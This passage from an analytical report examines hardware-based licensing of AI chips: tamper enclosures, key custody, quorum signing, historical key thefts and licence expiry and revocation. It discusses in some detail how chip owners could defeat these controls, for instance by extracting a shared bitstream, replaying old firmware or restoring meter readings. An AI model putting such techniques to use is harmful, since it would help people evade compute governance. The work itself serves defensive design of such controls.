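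PUF enclosures have limits too. Petrie and Aarne say that generating the key can take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure still needs active sensors while the chip is running. The key also has to pass through ordinary wires and registers after the circuit derives it. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires and registers without first destroying the PUF.

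Even a very good enclosure gives a determined attacker many chances. Suppose it defeats 99 attempts out of 100, and each failure costs the attacker one chip. Someone prepared to lose 100 chips would have a

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 63%

chance of succeeding at least once, and with 300 chips the chance would be 95%. This assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the failures, which is generous to the defender. With a shared bitstream, one success is enough.

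### Heat and packaging

Engineers developed most of these protections for smart cards, microcontrollers and cryptographic modules, which use little power. O'Gara and colleagues report that nobody has tested them extensively on chips that train AI models.

Heat is the most obvious difficulty. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of that heat has to get past the protective barrier. Petrie and Aarne say the barrier can lie between the chip and its cooler, but then it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. It can also surround the cooler, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall. For air cooling, they suggest filling the openings with a metallised foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

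An AI accelerator's package contains separate pieces of silicon, which creates another weakness. O'Gara and colleagues warn that someone might take the pieces apart and reassemble them without altering any single chip. They suggest pairing the components, so that each checks the others' identities and does not work in a new combination. In a redacted accelerator, the designer would also have to decide which piece held the device key. If that piece decrypted a bitstream for a fabric on another piece, the unencrypted bitstream would cross the connection between them every time the accelerator started.

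The size of the enclosure determines how much data crosses its boundary. FlexHEG needs to encrypt that data, because otherwise an owner could read or alter it on the way between chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips and can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second, so encrypting that traffic would take

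(900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75) / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3%

of its computing power. If the memory lay outside the enclosure, encrypting memory traffic would take another 11%. Dedicated circuits might reduce both figures. An authority that only wanted to hide a bitstream wouldn't need to encrypt all this, since the bitstream crosses the boundary only when the chip starts.

### Repairs and false alarms

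Data centres replace parts when they fail, and an enclosure makes that harder. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that enclosures never be opened once sealed. They expect large ones, around a server tray or a whole rack, to be quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip. But if 3% of chips fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have an 89% chance of at least one failure within a year. The manufacturer could include spare chips and let the rack keep running without the broken ones. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and a dead one disrupts the routes between the others.

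False alarms could cost more than repairs. Suppose each chip has its own enclosure, which gives a false alarm once in a hundred years on average. That rate is excellent for a single chip, but 100,000 chips would have 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. A training run that used 10,000 of the chips for 90 days would have about 25.

If every alarm permanently disabled a chip, the owner would lose 1% of the fleet each year and almost 5% over five years. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the extra cost that owners would tolerate at 1% to 2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it. False alarms alone would use up that allowance, leaving nothing for the enclosures. Enclosing whole racks wouldn't reduce the losses if each rack had the same alarm rate, because each of the about 14 alarms a year would disable 72 chips. Less sensitive sensors would reduce the losses but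 make real intrusions easier to miss.

A milder kind of false alarm has already happened. Nvidia warned customers that some genuine H100-generation chips could fail attestation, the process by which a chip proves its identity and condition. A repair feature that permanently switches off faulty memory channels changed the hardware measurements that attestation checks, and older drivers didn't recognise the new values. Nvidia could fix this by updating the driver, but an update would not have reversed the damage if a failed check had erased a key or blown fuses.

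### What existing products protect against

The startup TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says they prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but the company doesn't appear to have published any test results.

There is more evidence on confidential computing, which lets customers use a rented machine without its operator seeing their data. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that each H100 carries an identity key fused into it by its maker. A fixed part of the chip verifies this key, and the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Customers send encrypted data to the chip, which decrypts it internally. An authority that wanted device keys in AI chips could start from a similar design.

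The protection has quickly expanded to cover more chips at once. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could describe only an early version that worked within a single server. Intel's documentation (2026) now covers attestation for groups of H100 or B200 chips, and VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among the 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors in a rack.

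Encrypting more connections makes it harder for a cloud company's staff or software to spy on customers, but it is little evidence that a chip can withstand an owner with a laboratory. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's security features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (October 2025) confirmed that researchers with physical access had defeated the confidentiality of encrypted memory in its servers. AMD doesn't plan a fix, because it never designed the feature to withstand physical attacks. That is a defensible choice for a product that protects customers in well-guarded data centres, but a licensing authority couldn't leave physical attacks out of its design.

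Independent testing is also hard. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes experiments on the only open-source part of Nvidia's system, the driver component that runs inside the operating system. The researchers sent their security findings to Nvidia, but had to infer how some other components work because their experiments couldn't reach them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) list proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles to checking claims about the system. An authority could demand more access than outside researchers get, but foreign buyers would still have to trust the results.

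### Keeping no secret on the chip

Petrie responds to these problems by giving the owner nothing worth extracting. In the main design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the thousands of blocks hold only a public key. In most security problems, the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie argues that having so many blocks reverses this, because the attacker has to defeat one after another.

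Redaction can't easily copy this. A designer could scatter the hidden logic over thousands of small fabrics, which would give an attacker more bits to read, but reading them on one chip would still be enough.

Petrie's argument depends on untested assumptions. Auditors would have to confirm that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks, and Petrie acknowledges that random number generators are difficult to verify. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block once designers add protection against side channels and deliberately induced errors. Larger blocks may still be practical. If this protection made each block five times as large, 10,000 blocks would add 2.5% to the H100's transistor count instead of 0.5%. But more transistors don't guarantee that the protection works, and testing it would require a skilled team to try to defeat it on a real chip.

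### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

How strong the protection must be is disputed. The 2024 memo sets the highest standard, that there should be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without destroying the device. The reasoning is that punishment is useless after a catastrophe, and that rival states will restrain themselves only if they are confident nobody else can cheat. The memo anticipated convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures power consumption, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEG among designs without a working prototype.

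Ansari considers absolute protection unnecessary because companies and non-state groups will comply if cheating costs more than a licence. States could defeat the protection on single chips, but doing so on thousands would be uneconomical, and inspectors could look for traces of tampering. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of nuclear material and visits the sites that hold it.

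Much of the disagreement depends on whether inspectors can get in. The memo presents FlexHEG as a way to do without human inspections, while Ansari's standard relies on them. Ansari acknowledges that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Petrie and Aarne partly reconcile the two positions. They think tamper-evident enclosures are enough to verify what chips did in the past, but that a promise about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip if tampered with, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could otherwise break the promise at any time. A licence restricts future use, so it would therefore need the disabling kind.

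Inspection also works much better against attacks on many chips than against an attack on one. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and has tampered with 10,000 of them. An inspector who examined 50 at random would have a

1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup> = 99.5%

chance of finding at least one. If the owner had opened a single chip to read a shared bitstream, the chance would be 0.05%.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors could investigate any that went silent. But if 3% of chips fail each year, about eight of the 100,000 would fail every day. The authority would have to collect and examine every silent chip to find one that somebody had opened, and by then the owner might already have the bitstream.

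Ansari's standard therefore suits Petrie's off-switches, where cheating on a large scale requires tampering with many chips. Redaction with a shared bitstream needs a standard much closer to the memo's, because every enclosure must resist every buyer for as long as the chips are worth using. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and say that the cost per device is hard to estimate. With a shared bitstream, only the cost of breaking into the first device matters, because the same bitstream works in the others.

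## Keeping the authority's own keys: theft, loss and abuse

An attacker who can't break into a chip can try the authority instead. If licences are signed, the authority's most important secrets are a few issuing keys, each a few dozen bytes long. A hardware security module (HSM) can generate an issuing key and sign licences with it without ever releasing it. The chip's designer and the factory need only the public key, so the private key can stay in a single building.

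Redaction leaves the authority with more to guard: the bitstream, the design and tools behind it and, unless the chips generate their own key pairs, a database of device keys. The authority can't keep all of this to itself, because the designer compiles and tests the bitstream, and the programming site loads it into the chips or encrypts a copy for each one. An HSM could encrypt the copies without exposing the bitstream to the site's staff, but the engineers who wrote the redacted module have already seen it. This means at least one company knows the bitstream before the authority does, unless the authority designs chips itself.

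### Theft

A thief who has the issuing key can sign any number of licences, and chips will accept them as the authority's own because the signatures are valid. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends hardware security modules (HSMs), strict control of who can enter the building, a quorum (a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign) and different keys for different batches of chips.

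An HSM stops an intruder from reading the key, but not from using it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that sign transactions, and it applies equally to a licence server. An intruder who controls the computer attached to the HSM can ask it for signatures. If a million chips with off-switches needed 230,000 licences a second, nobody could review the requests by hand. Software would have to approve them, and the intruder would try to fool that software.

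What an intruder could do with an hour of access depends on the type of licence. Each off-switch licence is tied to a nonce that a block has just generated, so the intruder could license only chips that were sending requests during that hour. The basic version of Petrie's firmware licence uses predictable serial numbers, so the intruder could sign licences years in advance. Each of these licences lasts just under six days, so about 315 would run a chip for five years.

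Separate keys for each batch limit the damage from a theft, but the batches have to be small. If an authority divided 100,000 chips into ten batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips, which is already the scale of misuse that Petrie wants to prevent. The keys also need to be guarded separately, since a thief who gets into a room with ten keys could take all ten. Small batches also cost more to make, because Petrie's design fixes the public key in the chip's wiring, so every batch would need at least one different mask at the factory.

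### Thefts from Microsoft and RSA

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) shows what a stolen signing key can do. Storm-0558, a hacking group that the board links to China, used a Microsoft key to sign its own access tokens. A token is much like a licence, because a computer accepts it based on its signature. The group used the tokens to open the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

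Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but retired it late. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made Microsoft's systems accept it for business and government accounts too. Batch keys would fail in the same way if chips accepted keys meant for other batches. A chip wired with only its own batch's public key would be safe from that particular mistake.

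The State Department discovered the intrusion from a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive subscription. By then the group had been reading some mailboxes for weeks. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but nine months later it still didn't know how or when the group had got the key. Microsoft's post *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) had suggested a likely cause. Two months after publishing it, the company told the board that the post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024.

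A licensing authority would find a theft even harder to detect. Storm-0558 had to present its tokens to Microsoft's servers, and its victims had good reason to look for intruders. A forged licence doesn't have to leave the data centre that uses it, and the chips' owner is unlikely to report it. The authority might notice only that it had stopped receiving licence applications for some chips, which would also happen if the chips broke or their owner switched them off. The Stack reports that the board advised cloud companies to record every token they issue and reject any that isn't on record, but a chip without a connection to the authority can't check such a record.

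The 2011 theft from RSA, a security company, is a closer precedent for a database of device keys. RSA's SecurID tokens are small devices that display changing codes for logging in. According to Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*, each token calculates its codes from its own secret seed, which can't be changed. In March RSA disclosed that attackers had got into its systems, and its chairman assured customers that the stolen information did not allow a successful direct attack on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA offers to replace compromised SecureID tokens* reports that he later acknowledged that attackers had used it against Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor.

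Tens of millions of people used RSA's tokens when the attack happened. RSA did not say at the time exactly what the attackers took, but the Cyber Safety Review Board says they stole the secret keys that generate the tokens' codes. Giving every device its own secret does little to protect the devices if the manufacturer keeps copies of all the secrets in one place.

Stealing even a small part of the key database would do more harm with redacted chips than with SecurID tokens. A stolen seed lets a thief imitate only one token, but all the chips share one bitstream, and a thief can read it with a single device key and that chip's encrypted file.

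Firmware keys are another useful comparison, because a computer that checks its firmware at startup relies on a public key much as a licensed chip would. In 2023 the security company Binarly reported that files stolen from the computer maker MSI included private keys for signing the firmware of dozens of its products. In 2024 it reported that hundreds of computer models trusted a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", whose private half had leaked. The manufacturers had apparently never replaced the sample key from their firmware supplier. An authority would also need test keys while its chips were in development, and would have to make sure none stayed in the final design. However, stolen firmware keys mostly help attackers take over someone else's computer, whereas forged licences would benefit the chips' owner.

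### Loss

If an attacker or an accident destroyed every copy of the issuing keys, the chips that depend on them would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that chips survive a break in communications, but these licences would only delay the shutdown if the keys were lost. The main countermeasure is to keep several encrypted backups in different places. But each backup is another target for thieves, and whatever unlocks the backups must be backed up too.

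Loss is much less of a problem with redaction, because the bitstream exists in many working copies, though these also make it easier to steal. Chips that have their own encrypted copies would keep working even if the authority's archive burned down, and the designer could recompile the module from its source code. If the authority had also lost its only copies of the device keys, it couldn't send corrections to chips already in use, but they would still run.

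Fear of an outage can also lead people to keep using keys for too long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* reports that Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure was linked to a major outage. This left the 2016 key in service for Storm-0558 to use. An authority whose mistake could halt 100,000 chips would have the same reason to avoid replacing its keys.

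### Three signatures out of five

A quorum protects against both theft and loss. Suppose five organisations each have a private key, and a chip accepts a licence only if at least three of them have signed it. A thief who steals two keys cannot issue a licence. If a fire destroys two keys, the other three organisations can still issue licences.

In general, if a licence needs k signatures out of n, the scheme withstands k − 1 thefts and n − k losses. These add up to n − 1 whatever k is, so better protection against theft always means worse protection against loss:

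| Signatures required | Keys a thief can take without being able to issue a licence | Keys that can disappear without blocking licences | Key holders who can block licences by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft in a given year. A single issuing key would then have a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands. With five keys, the chance that a thief gets at least three is

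10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12%

or about one in 860. But this assumes that the thefts are independent. If all five organisations bought the same model of HSM, one flaw could expose every key. If all five ran the same software to approve requests, an intruder who learned to fool it once could collect all the signatures without stealing anything.

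A quorum protects a bitstream much less well than it protects signing keys. Holders of signing keys never have to bring their keys together, because each can sign separately and the chip counts the signatures. The authority could split its stored copy of the bitstream so that any three of five holders could reconstruct it and any two would learn nothing. But the holders would normally have to reassemble it before anyone could load it or encrypt it for a chip, and one machine would contain the whole secret during that time.

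### The Clipper chip's two agents

The American government built a system of this kind in the 1990s. The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls, but the government kept a way to decrypt them for lawful wiretaps. *Key Escrowing Today*, a 1994 paper by Denning and Smid, describes the custody arrangements. Both knew the programme first-hand, since Smid managed it and Denning was one of its outside reviewers.

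Each chip had its own 80-bit key, which the government split between two agents, the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A computer generated one component at random and XORed it with the key to get the other. For example, if a four-bit key were 1011 and the random component 0110, the other component would be 1101. Someone with only one component learns nothing about the key, but XORing the two components recovers it.

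The government programmed the chips in a high-security room, with officers from both agents present. If one officer had to step out, everyone had to leave, and it took both agents to unlock the door again. The computer made four encrypted copies of each component. Officers carried them away in numbered, tamper-detecting packages, and each agent divided its copies between a main store and a backup. The backups were essential because losing every copy of either component would have made the key unrecoverable.

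The equipment could program about 120 chips an hour, so programming 100,000 would have taken nearly five weeks of continuous operation. That pace might be acceptable for installing device keys once, but it is too slow for issuing licences every day. Denning and Smid expected a later version to automate much of the process.

Clipper shows that two agencies can design and operate split custody. It is much weaker evidence that split custody resists attack, because the agencies had not yet released any operational keys when Denning and Smid wrote, and their article does not assess how well the safeguards worked. Clipper also had the same weakness as a split bitstream, because the parts had to be reassembled for use. To decrypt a call, officers brought both components to a machine that reassembled the chip's key, and a law enforcement agent was responsible for erasing it afterwards. All Clipper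 chips also shared a second key.

The best-known attack on Clipper bypassed the agents, so good custody of the keys would not have prevented it. Every encrypted call carried a field that allowed the government to recover the key for that call, and a 16-bit check value was meant to prevent users from sending a false field. Matt Blaze used a prototype of a related device to show that someone could find a false field in about 42 minutes that would pass the check. Denning and Smid replied that this was too slow for live telephone calls and that finished products would limit the number of attempts.

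The comparison with AI chips is limited, because if the agents had lost all their keys, Clipper telephones would have kept working and only the wiretaps would have failed. Both agents also belonged to the executive branch of the same government, so splitting the keys between them could restrain a dishonest official but not the government. NIST (1994) recorded complaints from 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals that it had not announced the details of the escrow system when it proposed the standard. Other objectors pointed out that nobody had named the agents. According to Crypto Museum, only one product, an AT&T telephone encryptor, ever used the chip.

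### Abuse, coercion and control by several states

An authority could abuse its own keys. It could refuse licences to a company or a country for reasons unrelated to safety, either by its own choice or because a government ordered it to. HSMs and backups don't prevent this, because they only protect against theft and loss. Petrie leaves decisions about who gets a licence outside the scope of the off-switch design, but suggests that chips could require consent from several independent parties.

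Under a three-of-five rule, it takes at least three hostile or intimidated key holders to cut anyone off. This helps only if the holders answer to different governments, because five agencies of one state would all receive the same order.

A redacted chip is harder to cut off once it is working, because its owner already has the bitstream. The authority could still refuse to activate new chips, and if it had to send the bitstream again at every start, it could also refuse to send it.

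*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how states might share control. One option is for chips to accept a licence signed by any one of several major states. This protects very well against a state that wants to deny licences to others, because all the signing states would have to refuse before anyone lost access. But any of them could license whatever it liked, including its own secret projects, and a thief would need only one state's key. Requiring every state to sign would make theft much harder, but it would also let each state block everyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this kind of shared control as "akin to distributing a veto".

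The same study of international security suggests requiring more states to sign a change to the rules than to renew them. All the major states would have to sign a change. Each version of the rules would expire after a period such as three months, but a smaller number of states could extend it, so one state couldn't shut everything down by refusing to sign. If renewal required two of three states, two could still refuse together to extract concessions from the third.

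Letting a single state extend the rules would remove that threat but make cheating easier. A state could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. The study suggests keeping each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign conflicting messages, though the details need more research. It also warns about a state that has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions on its own chips. That state could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign anything more, while its own kept running.

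The quorum would need protection. In Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' *Interim Report* (2024), each update can change who may approve the next one and how many votes it needs. A group with enough votes could therefore use one update to exclude everyone else. Petrie and Aarne later noted that different kinds of update could require different numbers of signatures, so changing the membership could require everyone's consent.

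Ansari rated multiparty approval of training runs as speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, who would choose the signatories or how much delay the approvals would add. It is also unclear what should happen when a signatory doesn't reply. Counting silence as consent would make that party's key pointless, but counting it as refusal would let a broken server block approval. The rating may be too harsh for a plain chip licence with three signatures, since the chip only has to count them and doesn't need to recognise a training run. But most of Ansari's open questions would remain, and O'Gara and colleagues list licences issued by several parties as a subject for further research.

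### Keys that outlast their algorithm

A signature scheme can also fail even if the people who guard the keys make no mistakes. If new mathematics or faster computers make it practical to work out the authority's private key from its public key, anyone who does so can sign licenses as the authority. A chipmaker that chooses an algorithm today may need one to four years to build it into a chip, and owners may then use the chip for five years or more. The algorithm therefore has to stay secure for perhaps a decade.

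Petrie puts the public key in the wiring because a key written into the chip after manufacture could be the wrong one, by accident or sabotage. But nobody can change the wired key later. Ansari notes the same problem with cryptographic hardware in general, where replacing an obsolete algorithm means replacing the hardware.

A key's safety margin can shrink over time, as it has with RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number. Researchers publicly factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999 and an 829-bit one in 2020. Keys of 1,024 bits were once common, but standards bodies have advised against them for more than a decade. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which depend on a different mathematical problem, so progress in factoring doesn't threaten it directly.

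A large quantum computer would break both kinds of signature. Petrie recommends making some blocks resistant to quantum computers, but in 2025 described the suitable public-key algorithms as still under review. NIST had approved its first two standards for such signatures in August 2024. These signatures are larger than elliptic-curve ones. In the smallest version of one standard, ML-DSA, a signature is 2,420 bytes instead of 64, so one set of licences for a chip with 10,000 blocks would grow from 0.64 megabytes to 24. Wiring the 1,312-byte public key into a block would take about 10,500 transistors at one per bit. That is a quarter of Petrie's estimate for the whole block, not counting the circuit that checks the signature.

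With redaction, if the authority encrypts the bitstream with each chip's public key, someone could copy the encrypted file today and decrypt it once the algorithm is broken. A signature contains nothing to decrypt, so breaking a signature algorithm helps a thief only while chips still accept signatures made with it.

In case signatures fail, Petrie suggests several variants, including a block that shares a 256-bit secret with the authority and checks licences with AES, an encryption standard that quantum computers threaten much less than elliptic-curve signatures. Someone who broke those signatures would still have to get past these blocks. But the authority would have to keep a copy of every block's secret. With 1,000 such blocks in each of 100,000 chips, it would have to guard a database of 100 million secret keys, similar to the one RSA lost.

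## Expiry, revocation and recovery after a leak

A licensing authority also needs ways to withdraw what it has issued. Engineers use the word "revocation" for three different remedies. The authority may want to end a chip's permission if the chip goes missing or its owner breaks the rules. It may have to cancel a chip's identity if someone copies its device key and can pose as that chip. If a thief has the issuing key or the bitstream, the authority has to replace a secret that many chips depend on.

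| What the authority withdraws | With expiring licences | With basic redaction |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's permission | It stops renewing the licence | It has no means of doing so once the owner has the bitstream |
| One chip's identity | It strikes the device key off its list and sends that chip no more licences | It sends that chip nothing new, but the chip keeps what it has |
| The issuing key or bitstream | Every chip has to stop accepting the old key | The old bitstream still completes every chip of the design |

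Cancelling an identity is the easiest, because the authority keeps the list of genuine device keys on its own computers and no message has to reach the chip. Licensing the chip again afterwards is harder. Its owner may be the victim of the theft and will want new licences, but the chip can't prove that it is genuine with a key that someone else also has, so it would probably have to go back to a trusted facility for a new key.

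### Why the authority can't recall a bitstream

A redacted chip needs its bitstream every time it starts, so its owner will usually keep a copy nearby. The authority can ask the owner to delete it, but can't check that every copy is gone. Encrypting the copy with the chip's device key prevents other chips from using it, but the chip that the authority now wants to stop can still read it.

Sending the chip a message to stop is no more reliable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* rejects "off" messages because nobody can be sure of reaching a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Even if the chip's location is known, its owner can block the message by unplugging a cable. A message telling the chip to erase its bitstream would fail for the same reason.

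### What an expiring permission requires of the chip

The published licensing designs therefore rely on permissions that lapse unless the authority renews them. This works only if the owner can't reactivate an expired permission.

The simplest attack would be to resubmit an old licence. In the off-switch design, each licence must match a fresh random number (a nonce), so an old one doesn't work. For designers who don't trust random number generators, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also describes a counter made of antifuses, which are links that a circuit can close permanently. Each licence uses up one antifuse. A block that took a new licence every day for five years would need 1,826 antifuses, and the design allows 2,000. But closing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker might be able to cut off that supply.

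An owner might also try to restore an old meter reading. If the chip kept its remaining allowance in ordinary permanent memory, the owner could copy the memory while the allowance was full and write the copy back after the allowance ran out. A stored record of used licences could be restored in the same way. Petrie notes that signing the record would not prevent this, since the old record also has a genuine signature. In both the firmware and the off-switch designs, the allowance therefore disappears when the power goes off. Lawful owners lose the rest of a licence at every restart, and smugglers lose it too because they have to unplug a chip to move it.

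Owners could also avoid the licence check by running old firmware. Versions from before the licensing scheme contain no such check but still have the chipmaker's valid signature, so a chip that checked only signatures would run them. The usual defence is a ratchet, a counter that can only go up and sets the oldest version the chip will accept. Petrie suggests that the factory advance the ratchet on new chips and that owners advance it on chips already sold, with attestation to confirm that they have. The ratchet also has to advance when a bug is fixed, because a chip that its owner hasn't updated since the fix can run the flawed version indefinitely. The off-switches avoid this problem because the check is part of each block's wiring.

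Basic redaction has none of these protections. After a restart, the owner can load the same bitstream again, because the chip has no nonce or counter to detect the reuse. Some commercial eFPGAs check a signature before loading, but an old bitstream's signature is still valid, so the loader would also need a ratchet to reject it. Nothing clears the fabric while the power stays on, so a chip that is never restarted can keep running without further approval from the authority.

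### How long a licence should last

A seven-day licence limits a diverted chip to about seven days of use after the authority stops renewing. It also lets a lawful owner who has just renewed keep using the chip through an outage of up to seven days. A one-day licence reduces both periods to one day. The licence length sets both limits because the chip can't distinguish a refused renewal from a lost connection.

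The next table shows what this means for 100,000 chips in continuous use, if their renewal dates are evenly spread and owners renew only when a licence runs out.

| Licence length | Renewals per day, and chips that stop on each day of an outage | Days until an outage has stopped every chip | Licences per chip in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 1 | 1,826 |
| 7 days | about 14,300 | 7 | 261 |
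| 30 days | about 3,300 | 30 | 61 |

Hardware can rule out the shorter periods, as it would for a firmware-licensed chip with only a hundred spare fuses.

The table also applies to outages that the authority causes on purpose. Petrie wants regulators to be able to withhold licences widely if a developer discovers that an AI system has very dangerous capabilities. With seven-day licences, such a halt would take a week to stop every chip. Owners could protect themselves against accidental outages by renewing early, but an owner who renewed a seven-day licence every day would always have at least six days left, including when the authority called a halt.

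How much an owner could do in those days depends on how many chips they have. As a yardstick, O'Gara and colleagues mention a US executive order, since revoked, that made developers report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At the H100's top speed for simple operations, 10,000 chips could perform

10,000 × 604,800 seconds × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>

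operations in a week, about an eighth of that threshold. With 100,000 chips, the owner would pass it in just under six days, although real training runs reach only part of the top speed. One-day licences would hold even the larger group to about a sixth of the threshold. An authority could reasonably give short licences to owners of very large clusters and longer ones to everyone else. It wouldn't have to change the chips to do this, because each licence states its own allowance. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right amount of work per licence as an open question.

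All these figures assume that the chips run continuously. The meters in both designs count work, so an idle chip uses up nothing and its licence has no expiry date. An owner who received a week's licence every week but ran the chip only half the time would have 26 weeks in reserve after a year. Petrie calls this stockpiling, and suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. In the firmware design, the reserve consists of unused files, which survive a restart and would still work after a smuggler had moved the chip. With off-switches, most of the reserve would be in the chip's allowance, which the next power cut would erase.

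### When renewals can't get through

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that an attacker who can't break into a data centre's chips could still stop them by cutting the connection to the authority. It recommends licences that last for days and emergency alternatives to the connection, such as satellite links or couriers with storage devices.

A courier could carry the nonces and licences on a pocket-sized drive. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, a full set of nonces takes up 16 gigabytes and the licences take up 64. With the larger quantum-resistant signatures, the licences would take up about 2.4 terabytes, which would still fit on a drive but would take more than two days to send over a satellite link of 100 megabits per second. The courier has to make a round trip because the authority can't sign a licence until it has the nonce. Seven-day licences would leave time for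 the trip, but one-day licences usually wouldn't.

A power failure during a network outage would be much worse than the outage alone. Chips with off-switches restart with no allowance, and their new nonces don't match any earlier licence. They stay off until someone restores the connection or a courier returns, however long their last licences were meant to run. The firmware design is more resilient because a chip can load the next unused licence from its memory. An authority that wants this resilience has to accept some stockpiling of licences.

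Some data centres keep their chips off the internet permanently for security. Under the firmware design, their owners would collect the chips' identity numbers and send them to the regulator by email or through a website. Petrie thinks owners could automate most of this reporting, and that the large companies that own most AI chips could manage it. The regulator could also reduce the work by issuing several licences at a time. But if it issued four seven-day licences together, it would need up to 28 days to halt an isolated data centre. With off-switches, an isolated data centre would have to exchange nonces and licences with the regulator at every renewal, which is 52 times a year with seven-day licences and 365 times with one-day licences.

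### Locks whose keys change

Some locking schemes can change their keys while a chip is in service. These schemes were designed to stop other attackers, so they may not provide the means of revocation that redaction lacks.

Williams (2022), in *Secure Key Updates for Dynamically Reconfigurable Logic Locked Designs*, proposes a way to replace a leaked key shared by many devices. The method puts the locking gates in small areas of an FPGA that can be reconfigured while the rest keeps running. Replacing an XOR gate with an XNOR gate flips the corresponding bit of the correct key. Williams tested this on a commercial chip that combines an FPGA with an ordinary processor, using a tiny benchmark circuit with three locking gates. After the correct key changed from 000 to 101, the new key gave the right output for all 32 possible inputs and the old one did not. Wrong keys corrupted almost half of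 the output bits.

The experiment shows that a lock can change in the field, although three bits allow only eight keys. Williams wanted to prevent piracy and protect the key from hacked software, so only an isolated part of the processor can handle the key. The thesis does not analyse a physical attack by the owner. The device chooses each new key at random, without an outside authority.

*Cute-Lock* (2025) uses several keys, and the circuit works only if each arrives at the right time. It considers an attacker who buys a working chip and uses a solver to work out the keys. Someone who obtained the whole sequence of keys could presumably keep using it, because it doesn't expire. In *ALL-MASK* (2022), a processor core generates the key inside the chip, partly because of doubts about how safely chips can store keys. Its reconfigurable gates are meant to hinder reverse engineering and removal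 of the lock. Neither scheme gives an authority a way to end a permission.

Das and colleagues published SOAR, the redaction scheme with a changing key, in 2025. Its full title, *Secure Once, Adapt at Runtime with eFPGA-Based Redaction for IP Protection*, says its purpose is to protect designs. Its threat model probably doesn't include an owner who opens the chip. The same researchers left physical extraction out of their later work on *NuRedact* and said they were following earlier redaction research, which presumably includes their own.

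Even a perfectly secure key change would not make a redacted chip's old bitstream useless, because the surrounding silicon is fixed and the old bitstream still supplies what is missing. Williams's lock could change along with the key because the whole circuit was inside an FPGA. If the authority divided a redacted chip's secret between two fabrics and changed both, an owner could make the chip work again by restoring both old versions. To prevent this, the authority would need a loader that rejects old versions, which would rely on a signature check and a ratchet, as the firmware design does.

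### What the authority can repair after a leak

Some leaked secrets are much easier to replace than others:

| What has leaked | What the authority can change remotely | What needs new silicon |
|---|---|---|
| One device key | Its list of genuine chips | Nothing, if the chip can take a new key |
| Issuing key, with the matching public key in firmware | The public key, on chips whose owners install an update | Nothing, on those chips |
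| Issuing key, with the matching public key in the wiring | Nothing | The public key |
| Shared bitstream | The bitstream, but the old one still works unless the loader refuses it | A different missing part |

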